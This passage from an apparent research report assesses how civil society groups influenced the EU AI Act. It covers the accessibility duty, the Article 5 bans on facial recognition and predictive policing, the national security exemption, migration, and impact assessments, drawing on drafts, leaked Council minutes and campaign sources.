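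Her finding suggests that Parliament was likely to add some rights protection whichever group asked, so a match between a group's demand and Parliament's position is not enough to show the group's influence. A demand about policing that survived the Council would be stronger evidence because it was less likely to succeed, as Klüver found for justice and home affairs in general.

Researchers can compare the speeches and amendments of individual members of the Parliament with lobbyists' position papers. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) does this for all policy fields between 2014 and 2019, using 48,970 position papers from 2,558 lobbying organisations, 51,432 speeches and almost 105,000 amendments. A language model summarised each paper and, for each amendment, wrote a sentence that a lobbyist who wanted the change might have written.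 Software then looked for papers and amendments with similar meanings, which catches borrowed ideas as well as copied words.

The study had no list of true lobbying links to test this on, so it used retweets between members and lobbyists, and later published meetings, as a substitute. The best method ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The links also followed ideology, with centre-left groups close to organisations working on social causes.

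Suresh and colleagues stress that similar views do not show that a lobbyist influenced anyone. They left individual companies out of the data, reasoning that associations usually represent them. They also excluded amendments that added or deleted whole articles, because the language model tended to invent reasons for them. The method would therefore miss some of the most important additions to the AI Act if applied unchanged, such as the Parliament's new article on foundation models.

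### Adding the meetings

A match between a demand and a clause is stronger evidence of influence if the lobbyist met the clause's writer after making the demand and before the clause appeared. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a Transparency International EU study from October 2026, tried this approach on another law. It combined published records of meetings with companies' positions on "Omnibus I", which cut back EU rules on companies' sustainability reporting and their responsibility for harm in their supply chains.

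Kergueno and colleagues put the lobbying meetings and the changes to the law on one timeline. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis took office on 1 December 2024 and declared 12 meetings with lobbyists, eight of them about simplifying regulation, before he presented the proposal on 26 February 2025. On 6 February the Commission held a closed round table for 110 organisations, of which at least two-thirds were from business and only 13 were self-declared non-governmental organisations. The final directive, adopted in February 2026, reduced the number of companies covered and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Kergueno and colleagues judge that it closely reflects the demands of a narrow group within industry. ExxonMobil, which had met Dombrovskis the day before the round table, later claimed that one of the two laws had been "modified because of our advocacy".

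This design is stronger than counting meetings, and researchers could use it for the AI Act, but it doesn't establish officials' motives. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced the omnibus in November 2024, three months before the round table, so officials may have invited companies whose views they already shared. ExxonMobil had reason to impress its shareholders, so its claim of influence calls for as much caution as a charity's. The records for the AI Act are also thinner. Even for Omnibus I, Transparency International EU needed 17 months and a formal application to obtain the round table's attendance list.

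### The coalition's own scorecard

The rights groups themselves published the most convenient list of their demands and results. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) is a joint analysis by eleven people from nine organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum. It compares the text of 6 March 2024 with the groups' collective demands under three headings: the rights of affected people, state surveillance, and corporate lobbying and the environment.

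It is a good source on what the groups wanted and where they failed, because campaigners have little reason to invent defeats. It is weaker on causes. The campaigners write that they "successfully persuaded" decision-makers to put transparency duties on deployers and convinced the institutions to require fundamental rights impact assessments. They blame a major loss, the high-risk exemption, on heavy industry lobbying. They give no evidence that their arguments or the lobbying caused these outcomes.

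Some details also need checking. They write that the first draft "completely neglected" the environmental risks of AI, but the Commission had listed environmental sustainability among the subjects for voluntary codes of conduct, as the Disability Forum noted in 2021. They also describe both emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as prohibited at work and in schools, although only the ban on emotion recognition is limited to those places.

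None of this makes the scorecard dishonest. It summarised three years of work for supporters, some weeks before the final vote. A researcher should take the list of demands from it, check each one against the clauses in the Act, and assess separately what caused each result.

### Accessibility, from voluntary codes to Article 16

The duty to make high-risk systems accessible to disabled people is one of the clearest gains in the scorecard. The European Disability Forum led the work on it.

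The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty and only encouraged providers of systems below the high-risk class to write voluntary codes, which might cover accessibility. In its position paper of November 2021 the Forum asked for binding requirements for every AI system, whatever its level of risk, in line with the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive on products and services. It argued that risk depends on who uses the system. A passenger who cannot operate the controls of a self-driving car is in danger, and so may be someone who cannot shut down a malfunctioning smart appliance, which the Act would treat as low-risk.

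The European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022), drafted with eight allied organisations, repeated the demand in April. It also offered legislators an easy way to meet the demand by referring to the Accessibility Act. Under that Act, a product that satisfies its technical requirements also counts as satisfying accessibility duties in other EU laws, so negotiators did not have to write technical rules of their own.

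| Version | What it requires on accessibility | The Forum's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing binding; a possible subject for voluntary codes (Article 69) | Falls short of the UN disability convention |
| Council's general approach, December 2022 | Nothing binding; still a subject for voluntary codes | Continued to press for a duty |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Providers must make high-risk systems comply with accessibility requirements (new point in Article 16) | A missed chance, because it covers only high-risk systems |
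| Final Act, 2024 | The same duty, with references to the EU's directives on accessible products and on public-sector websites (Article 16) | A partial victory |

The decisive step came in May 2023. Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that on 8 May the Forum publicly asked members of the Parliament for accessibility obligations and a reference to the Accessibility Act. The two lead committees voted on 11 May. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, the Forum's staff recall convincing the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs "at the last minute (about 3 days before the vote)", through hard work and "some miracles".

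The Forum gave this account to one of its funders, so it had a reason to claim credit. But it did so during the trilogues, before anyone knew whether the clause would survive, and the dates match the news report. Noori had joined as the Forum's AI policy officer only that January, and the staff called the fund's support a "gamechanger" for their capacity. One dedicated employee may therefore have made a difference where a general appeal in 2021 had not.

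The Parliament also added a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, and its wording provides separate evidence. The recital, which became recital 80 of the final Act, begins with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and describes the EU and its member states as "legally obliged to protect persons with disabilities from discrimination and promote their equality". The Forum's paper of November 2021 uses the same words. Both texts then discuss equal access to information and communications technologies, followed by privacy.

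Some of this overlap comes from the convention, which itself refers to access to technology on an equal basis with others. But both texts also summarise the same three of the convention's articles, in the same order and with the same verbs, so somebody in the Parliament almost certainly worked from the Forum's paper or from another document that had borrowed from it. This shows that legislators used the Forum's material when they wrote about accessibility, but a recital creates no duty by itself, so the overlap leaves open whether they would have written Article 16 without it.

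The main rival explanation is that the reference followed from existing law. The EU had joined the convention and was bound to promote accessible technology, and the Forum's own paper listed other EU laws that already referred to the Accessibility Act, including one on rail passengers' rights. A careful lawyer in any of the institutions might have added such a reference as a matter of routine.

The Digital Services Act counts against this explanation. The same institutions agreed on that law under the same convention in April 2022, and the European Disability Forum complained that they had made accessibility a voluntary good practice. Neither the legal background nor the Forum's opposition to a voluntary rule was therefore enough to produce a duty, so something else must have differed in 2023. It may have been the Forum's new employee, the coalition behind the Forum, or the existence of a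 high-risk class, which let legislators impose the duty on a limited number of products.

Others besides the Forum were asking for this. *AI Act and disability-centred policy*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes disability organisations, communities and public bodies as vocal on the subject since the start of the Act. The nine organisations that drafted the 2022 paper also lobbied together, so the coalition deserves more credit for the result than the Forum alone. The Parliament was adding rights protections in many places that year, and some of its members may have needed little persuading.

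Much less is known about why the governments accepted the clause. During the trilogues, the Forum's staff saw the member states as the remaining obstacle. No prominent opponent of the clause is on record, and governments had already adopted both directives it mentions, which must have made it easy to concede.

The European Disability Forum's verdict changed with the stage of the negotiations. On the day of the Parliament's vote, the Forum was "disappointed" that the duty stopped at high-risk systems. After the final deal, European Disability Forum's *AI Act agreement* described a duty of the same scope as a partial victory. The April 2024 scorecard, to which Noori contributed, said the clause "fulfills our call for accessibility", although its next sentence asked lawmakers to extend the clause to low-risk and medium-risk systems. The Forum's first demand, from November 2021, is the only fixed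 standard for judging all three statements. By that standard, the Forum got a binding duty and the reference it wanted, but only for high-risk systems, and accessibility is still voluntary for the rest.

It is fair to grade the Forum's influence on the Parliament's text as probable, and to treat the existing directives as part of the reason the Council consented. The amendments that members tabled in committee in 2022 could strengthen or weaken the case for influence on the Parliament. If one of them had already proposed the duty in the Forum's words, the last-minute meetings mattered less than the staff remember, and the 2021 paper mattered more.

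## Bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing

Governments gave up little when they accepted the accessibility clause. They stood to lose much more from Article 5, the list of banned uses, because the users rights groups most wanted to stop were police forces and border guards. Governments run both and also vote on EU laws. Klüver found that lobbyists of every kind rarely succeed in this field, so a ban that survived the Council is better evidence of influence than a clause nobody opposed.

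Five practices were in dispute. Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a database. The Act calls it "real-time remote biometric identification" because the rules also cover traits such as gait. The second practice is police running the same search later on recorded footage. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from the body, and biometric categorisation uses bodily data to sort people by traits such as ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Predictive policing estimates who is likely to commit a crime, or where crime will happen.

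### The campaigns

EDRi and its allies launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban facial recognition in public, in November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Their main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition whose rules appear in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. Organisers normally have 12 months to collect one million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission must meet them and reply formally, but it does not have to propose a law.

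The Commission registered the initiative against biometric mass surveillance on 7 January 2021. The organisers wanted EU law to prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance, and to limit private as well as public bodies (Wahl, 2021, *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*).

The petition gathered about 80,000 signatures, 8% of the million it needed, and almost 30,000 of them came from Germany. Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021) gives the collection period as 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022, which was longer than usual because of the pandemic. In Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the organisers point out that all six initiatives that had ever reached a million signatures used targeted advertising on social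 media, which a privacy campaign could hardly buy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the coalition's 76 member organisations claimed more than half a million supporters between them, and fewer than one in six of those people can have signed.

The campaign achieved more through complaints than through its petition. In Karlsruhe, the authorities dropped a plan for AI cameras in the city centre after the local Chaos Computer Club complained. Members of the coalition also filed complaints against Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022.

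Other statements made broader demands. Access Now's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights* summarises the joint statement of November 2021, in which over 110 organisations asked lawmakers to extend Article 5 to every AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights. They also wanted a way to add bans later without a new law.

Human Rights Watch and 149 other organisations issued a more detailed statement in July 2023, as the trilogues began. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) lists their demands: a ban on live and recorded facial recognition in public places, for all users and without exceptions; a ban on all predictive policing; a full ban on emotion recognition; and no blanket exemption for national security. A short version, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, has the same three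 headings that the coalition used for its scorecard nine months later. Because the groups chose their criteria before they knew the result, the scorecard is more trustworthy as a list of losses.

### Article 5 in four versions

The European Parliament published its amendments beside the Commission's wording, so the two are easy to compare. The Council's wording comes from its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted that December. *Packed with Loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of the final bans from the point of view of three civil liberties organisations.

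| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Ban on police use, with three exceptions | Same ban, wider exceptions | Ban for all users, no exceptions | Ban on police use, with three exceptions, mostly narrower |
| Facial recognition on recordings | No ban; high-risk | No ban | Ban, unless a court authorises a search linked to a serious crime | No ban; high-risk |
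| Emotion recognition | Transparency rules | Transparency rules | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education only |
| Biometric categorisation | Transparency rules | No ban | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected traits | Ban on inferring sensitive traits, with an exception for police |
| Predictive policing | No ban | No ban | Ban on assessments from profiling, personality, location or past crimes | Ban on profiling individuals, unless it supports an officer's own assessment |

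In the Commission's version, police could use live facial recognition only to search for particular victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects of offences that were listed in the EU's arrest warrant law and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases. Each member state could choose whether to allow these uses.

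The Council loosened these conditions. It dropped the word "imminent", added threats to critical infrastructure, and let police search for suspects of other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. The Commission's definition of live identification had included "limited short delays", so that police could not escape the rules by briefly delaying a search. The Council replaced this with "instantaneously or near instantaneously", which would have made such evasion easier.

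The Parliament deleted all three exceptions. It also removed the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so the ban would have covered shops and stadiums as well as the police.

The final Act is closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Parliament's text. The adopted article, reprinted in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, replaces the arrest warrant list with an annex of 16 crimes and requires that the crime carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The word "imminent" is back, but only for threats to life or physical safety. For terrorism, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows that a "genuine and foreseeable" threat is enough. The ban does not cover private companies, and data protection law governs their use of the technology.

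These exceptions could still affect many people, because a camera has to scan everybody in a square to find one suspect. European arrest warrants targeted more than 6,000 suspects in 2021 alone, according to Green European Journal. The final list of crimes is shorter than the list for those warrants, so the figure is only a rough upper guide to how many suspects the exceptions could cover.

The Commission and EDRi disagreed on principle about searches of recorded footage. The Commission's proposal classed these searches as high-risk but did not ban them (Ni Loideain, 2021). Recital 32 of the Act justifies stricter rules for live searches by their immediate effect and the "limited opportunities for further checks". A police officer who studies last week's footage has time to notice a false match. EDRi answered that people fear being tracked just as much if the authorities take longer over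 it, and that recordings can expose years of somebody's movements. A more accurate system would weaken the recital's argument, which concerns the risk of error, but not EDRi's, which concerns the loss of anonymity.

### How the Parliament came to back full bans

Shortly before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, 40 MEPs called for a ban on biometric identification in public places, as Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules* reported. Reclaim Your Face, which had been contacting MEPs for months, claims credit for their support and for the partial ban in the Commission's draft.

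In June 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, also called for a ban. The Parliament did the same in a non-binding report that October.

The best evidence that the campaign had influence is from May 2022. Benifei and Tudorache had published their draft report in April. After campaigners met key members and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations, both rapporteurs announced their support for a ban. Tudorache said that he would personally table amendments to widen the ban in the draft, so he seems to have changed his position within weeks. Civil society groups seldom met his party group, the Liberals, and his support mattered more than another promise from the Greens.

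It is still unclear what persuaded Tudorache. Reclaim Your Face is the only source that connects the meetings to the announcement. The Parliament had endorsed a ban seven months earlier, so he may have been adopting the majority's position. Members such as Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, who sat with the Greens, also tabled amendments to prohibit remote biometric identification, as Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick Breyer related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows. Breyer needed little convincing because he had long opposed surveillance.

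The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *The initiatives that did not reach the 1 million signature threshold* states that the campaign "contributed directly" to the Parliament's position. The page adds little independent evidence, because the Forum is an official website that promotes this kind of petition and the page collects cases in which organisers of unsuccessful petitions thought they had made a difference. But the campaign began before any of the institutions took a position, and it reached the two people who controlled the draft, so it probably influenced the Parliament's ban on live facial recognition.

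The two lead committees approved the new bans in May 2023, and the full Parliament did the same in June by a large majority. Madiega lists the additions. Because members voted on a long package, the majority doesn't show how much support each ban had or how long members would defend it.

### What the Parliament gave up in December

The best account of the Council's side is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), written for the journalists' network Investigate Europe. It draws on more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, and on interviews with people who took part in the negotiations. The minutes are unusually good evidence because the ambassadors were speaking to each other and had no reason to impress the public. However, the journalists chose which remarks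 to quote, and most of their interviewees are anonymous.

In October 2023, when Spain held the Council's presidency, its ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain and the Netherlands were the only member states that admitted to using such systems. In November, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against a complete ban.

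Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban on emotion recognition to be proportionate and to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were also critical of extending the bans to law enforcement. France took the lead in defending biometric categorisation. In a paper of 24 November, it said it was "very important to preserve the possibility" of searching for people by signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, when they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary also wanted to allow live facial recognition for a longer list of crimes.

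The last trilogue began on 6 December. According to an official who was there, negotiators turned to the bans at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of other business. Spain wanted a deal before the European elections in June 2024 and before Hungary took over the presidency in July 2024.

Time pressure probably hurt the Parliament more than the governments. If the talks had failed, the police would have carried on under national and data protection law, which many governments could accept, while members of the Parliament who wanted new bans would have had none. The governments' preferences were much closer to this outcome, which Dür and colleagues call the reversion point, so they could wait.

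The Parliament gave up its ban on searches of recordings, the bans on emotion recognition in policing and border control, and the full ban on live facial recognition. It also accepted exceptions for police in the bans on biometric categorisation and predictive policing. In return, the official said, "every product would be authorised by an independent national authority", and high-risk uses would need registration and an assessment of their impact on fundamental rights. No published document shows which concessions were exchanged for which. Negotiators also discussed general-purpose AI that night, so the Parliament may have made some of these concessions in exchange for provisions elsewhere in the Act.

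The governments also compromised, as several had wanted dozens more crimes on the list, which ended up with 16. In March 2024, the Parliament adopted the weaker text by 523 votes to 46, as Madiega records. Most members who had voted for the full bans were evidently willing to accept partial ones.

### The national security exemption

A member state can avoid the bans by invoking national security. The final Act does not apply to systems developed or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them.

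The Council's text of November 2022 already exempted activities concerning national security, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", and the final Act contains the same phrase. Day and colleagues write that negotiators introduced this exemption in the last stages of the trilogues, but it was at least a year older. The Parliament's amendments to the article on the Act's scope added no such exemption, so the clause came from the governments. The groups that signed the statement of July 2023 had anticipated it.

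In the most quoted leak, from Coreper's meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The word "maintained" means that France was defending a clause already in the draft. The ambassadors agreed unanimously that day to send the draft to ministers. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemption to the will of a number of member states. The French remark shows how much France cared, but not that the others would have dropped the exemption without France's insistence.

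Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France at a later meeting. The nine countries have about 43% of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council, which takes at least four states with over 35%. Governments that supported the exemption would not necessarily have voted against the whole Act without it, but the Parliament's negotiators had reason to think that they could not get a law unless they accepted it. Someone on the Parliament's side told the journalists that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

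Legal experts disagree about how much the exemption allows. The coalition calls it a blanket exemption that EU treaties do not justify, and fears that governments could use it to introduce mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, notes that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 and 2022 that companies remain subject to EU law even when they keep data for national security reasons. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects little practical effect, because practices the AI Act does not cover may still be illegal under national constitutions. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replies that such safeguards mostly take effect after the damage is done, and that the people affected often cannot or will not complain.

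Ekker is right about the law, but van Brakel's objection is about who can use it. A protester who doesn't know that an intelligence service has scanned her face has no decision to challenge, and the Act's register would not help her because exempt systems do not have to appear in it.

### Governments or companies?

Day and colleagues blame both commercial lobbyists and security services for the weak protection of rights in the Act. For Article 5, the evidence suggests that governments were mainly responsible.

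The clearest sign that governments, rather than companies, drove the changes is that negotiators removed limits on the state and kept limits on companies. The Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in four areas. Negotiators kept the ban in work and education, where it mostly affects private employers, schools and the firms that sell to them, and dropped it in policing and border control, where the state is the user. The ban on biometric categorisation applies to companies but has an exception for the police. Negotiators also kept the Parliament's ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, which directly threatens companies like Clearview AI.

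The Council's draft fits this explanation. It widened the exceptions for police and removed crime analytics from the high-risk list, but it also extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies. A few days before ministers adopted the text, BusinessEurope (2022) particularly praised its definition of AI and its classification of high-risk systems, the parts that determined how many companies would have to comply.

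Governments also sought similar wording in the European Media Freedom Act, where AI companies had little at stake. Disclose's *France and six European states unite to authorise the spying on journalists* (2023) reports that France, Italy, Finland, Greece, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden wanted that law to allow surveillance of journalists in the name of national security. Four of the seven, including France, were among the nine governments that backed the exemption in the AI Act.

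Companies were also involved in the debate. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* records that, five days after the Commission published its proposal, a research chair in Grenoble and Microsoft held a closed workshop on the facial recognition rules with officials from three Commission departments. Nobody has shown that the workshop changed the text. In November 2023, France warned other ambassadors that firms might move to places with less concern for rights if the Act did not allow wider use. The Parliament's ban on live facial recognition would have applied to private businesses, so they benefited from its removal, but they could have done so without influencing the governments' position.

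France can fairly be called the main opponent of civil society groups on the national security exemption and biometric categorisation. Green European Journal also describes aggressive French lobbying of the Parliament over biometrics. France had a domestic motive, since in May 2023 its constitutional court had approved AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. But Spain was at least as important on predictive policing, and other governments led the resistance on emotion recognition. Greece demanded that any ban exclude prisons and border zones.

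Interior ministries plausibly played a role, but it is much less well documented. The Council's telecommunications working party examined the Act, rather than a home affairs one, although security officials followed it closely. A restricted paper by the Council of the European Union (2021) on AI and internal security discussed the proposal's bans and their exceptions for law enforcement soon after the proposal was published. The leaked minutes record what each government's ambassador said but not which ministry wrote the instructions. Establishing that would require the exchanges between ministries in Paris or Madrid.

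### Migration

The groups lost most completely on migration. The signatories of the July 2023 statement wanted to ban AI that assesses the risk posed by individual migrants, and systems that authorities use to "interdict, curtail and prevent" migration. A separate coalition, #ProtectNotSurveil, campaigned on behalf of people on the move.

The Parliament never adopted these bans. It added AI tools for identifying people at borders to the high-risk list, and its ban on emotion recognition included border management. Negotiators then dropped border management from that ban. Amnesty International and its partners conclude that none of the final bans "meaningfully apply" to migration. The high-risk list leaves out fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration. Forecasts can help authorities prepare shelter, but Day and colleagues warn that they can also help border guards push people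 back.

Secrecy and delay weaken the remaining rules. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The coalition calculated that AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as the one for asylum seekers' fingerprints, would not have to comply until 2030. According to Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*, the exemption for authorities' high-risk systems will last until at least 2031. Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties, adds that the Act does not protect people outside the EU, including the millions whose visa and travel permit applications AI will help to process.

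These outcomes fit the weak political position of the people affected. Many cannot vote in the EU and some have not yet reached it, so they could offer MEPs nothing in return for support. The specialists who spoke for them could rely only on argument, in the field where governments guard their powers most closely, as Palmiotto found.

### Partial bans: protection or permission?

Amnesty International and its partners argue that a ban with exceptions can be worse than none, because it signals to governments that the excepted uses are acceptable. They write that the Act opens the way to legalising some uses of live facial recognition in public for the first time in the EU. Day and colleagues add that national authorities had already prohibited particular uses under data protection law. In April 2021, for example, the Italian authority rejected a live facial recognition system that the police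 had acquired.

Negotiators defended the deal by arguing that police now need permission from an independent authority, and that serious uses are subject to registration and other safeguards. Several legislators made the same point about recorded footage. The coalition replied that police could easily get around the safeguards, and that under one passage, suspicion of any crime seems to be enough.

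Much of this dispute is about what the final Act should be compared with. For the groups, it improves on the Commission's proposal on four of the five practices. Whether it is better than having no Act depends on how well data protection law would have worked, and Day and colleagues give evidence on both sides. They mention the decisions against facial recognition, but concede that enforcing older laws usually requires case-by-case litigation, which has not been effective in preventing violations. A specific ban saves some of that work. The exceptions also give the police no power until a member state passes a law to use them.

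Hungary is an early test of the bans. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Three civil liberties organisations have since urged the Commission to take action against Hungary over its use of facial recognition. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that this use may directly breach Article 5, though Hungary could still invoke national security. The Act gives the groups a legal argument they previously lacked, but it also includes a national security exemption that was not in the Commission's proposal.

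### What each ban shows about influence

By the three grades, civil society groups achieved less in the final Act than the Parliament's vote of June 2023 would suggest. The bans Parliament voted for largely matched the groups' demands, but the groups lost most of that gain in the trilogues.

- **Live facial recognition: shared cause.** The groups probably influenced the Parliament's full ban. The final exceptions for finding suspects are narrower than the Commission's, but data protection authorities and many MEPs had wanted stricter limits too.
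- **Recordings: no change.** The practice was legal but high-risk in 2021 and still is. The added safeguards are conditions on its use, and the groups had asked for a ban.
- **Emotion recognition: shared cause.** The ban at work and in schools is new, but the Parliament was strengthening rights throughout the Act, and no government is on record as defending these uses.
- **Biometric categorisation: shared cause.** Here too the new ban mainly affects private users, while the police kept what France had asked for.
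- **Predictive policing: shared cause.** This is the closest call, because part of the ban survived the opposition of the presidency and at least three other governments.

The predictive policing ban would be the best place to look for stronger evidence. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation with a specialist interest in the ban, helped to draft the joint statement of November 2021. If Fair Trials' wording appeared in the amendments that MEPs tabled in 2022, or a negotiator confirmed using its cases in the trilogues, the grade would rise to probable influence. On national security, the Commission's proposal had excluded only military uses, but the final text also excluded national security uses. This moved the text away from the groups' demands, so a grade of "no change" is too generous.

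## Duties towards affected people and the high-risk exemption

The Act's bans cover a handful of practices, and far more people will encounter AI systems that it allows on conditions, for example when they apply for a job, a loan or a benefit. The Commission's 2021 proposal placed few duties on the organisations that use such systems. In their joint statement of November 2021, civil society groups therefore demanded impact assessments before use, a public record of who uses high-risk systems, rights to complain and to an explanation, and disclosure of the resources that AI consumes. The final Act contains some version of all four. However, the groups lost the dispute over the rule for deciding which systems count as high-risk, and most of the new duties depend on that classification.

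| Duty | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None | Nearly all deployers of systems in the listed areas | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, some banks and insurers |
| Registration by deployers | None (providers only) | Public authorities, except police, border and asylum authorities | Public authorities and the largest online platforms | Public authorities |
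| Complaint | None | To a market surveillance authority | To a national authority, with a right to take that authority to court | To a market surveillance authority |
| Explanation of a decision | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Energy and environment | Voluntary codes | Voluntary codes | Records for high-risk systems, duties for foundation models | Energy use of general-purpose models |

### Impact assessments

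A deployer making a fundamental rights impact assessment must work out whom a system will affect and how it could harm them before using it. The GDPR already required something similar for risky uses of personal data. Parliament's rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, took up the campaigners' demand for such an assessment, and Agence Europe gave "a future fundamental rights impact assessment" its own heading in its coverage of their April 2022 draft report.

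The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 required deployers to describe the foreseeable effects on fundamental rights, the particular risks to marginalised people and any harm to the environment, and to write a detailed plan for reducing them. A deployer that could not produce such a plan could not use the system and had to tell the authorities. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms also had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, "to best extent possible", and give them six weeks to respond. Parliament named equality bodies, consumer agencies, data protection agencies, employers' associations and trade unions as possible representatives. It did not name campaign groups or claimants' associations, although its wording allowed for them.

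The governments wanted no such duty, but on 24 November 2023, twelve days before the last trilogue, the Spanish presidency advised their ambassadors to accept one. In its note, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the presidency called some form of assessment "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. It proposed to limit the duty to public bodies and private firms providing services of general interest, and to matters that other assessments did not already cover. It also suggested replacing the six-week consultation with a notice to the market surveillance authority. The joint working draft attached to the note no longer contained the consultation, so negotiators had probably given it up before the last trilogue began.

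The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), which the presidency sent to the ambassadors in January 2024, described the result as a "light version" that was "relatively easy to comply with". The duty now also covered banks and insurers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The November proposal had not included them, so Parliament apparently won this addition in the last days.

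Amnesty International and its partners object that deployers must list the risks but need not prevent them or judge whether they are acceptable. Deployers only have to say what they will do once harm occurs. Day and colleagues had also wanted public authorities to assess the effect on the rule of law, but did not get this requirement. They hope the AI Office can repair some of the gaps through the questionnaire it must design for deployers.

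"Shared cause" is the safer grade for the campaigners' role in creating the duty. Both groups of critics write that they "successfully convinced" the EU institutions, but Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law contributed to both texts, so they count as one testimony. The campaigners' claim is supported by the fact that no government had asked for the duty and that they demanded it well before Parliament's vote. However, the GDPR offered a ready model, and Parliament was adding safeguards throughout the Act. Evidence that the 2022 amendments borrowed the campaigners' wording would be enough to raise the grade.

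The presidency also told the ambassadors that the assessment was "closely linked" to the bans and the exceptions for police. This fits the official's description of the December deal as an exchange of looser bans for more safeguards. If that description is right, governments accepted the coalition's gain on impact assessments partly in return for its losses on surveillance.

### Registration by public bodies

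The Commission's proposal would have required providers to register their high-risk systems in a public EU database. The database would have shown that a program for detecting benefit fraud existed, but not which cities used it. Rights groups wanted the organisations using these systems to register too, and later claimed credit for the change.

The drafts support a more modest claim, because the governments had already included a registration duty for public authorities in their general approach of December 2022, six months before Parliament voted. They exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities, but they also wrote the provision's toughest sentence, which bars an authority from using a system that it finds is missing from the database. The final Act includes that sentence, which was not in Parliament's version.

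Parliament also wanted the largest online platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers, to register their use of high-risk systems. The working draft of 24 November 2023 still included them, but the final law does not. Public authorities must tell the public when they use a high-risk system, but a bank or an employer does not have to. The authorities' register entries include a summary of the impact assessment, except in policing and migration, where the entries are not public. Governments and Parliament both wanted this duty, so its grade is also "shared cause".

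### Complaints and explanations

Parliament's text of June 2023 gave people the right to complain to a national authority, to take that authority to court, and to have a decision explained. These rights caused little trouble in the trilogues. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 25 September, lists the articles on complaints and explanations among those that staff had prepared for confirmation. It excludes the article on going to court, which is not in the final Act.

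Under the final wording, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Day and colleagues point out that the authority does not have to respond and only has to take the complaint into account in its investigations. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, provided the system is in one of the listed areas other than critical infrastructure.

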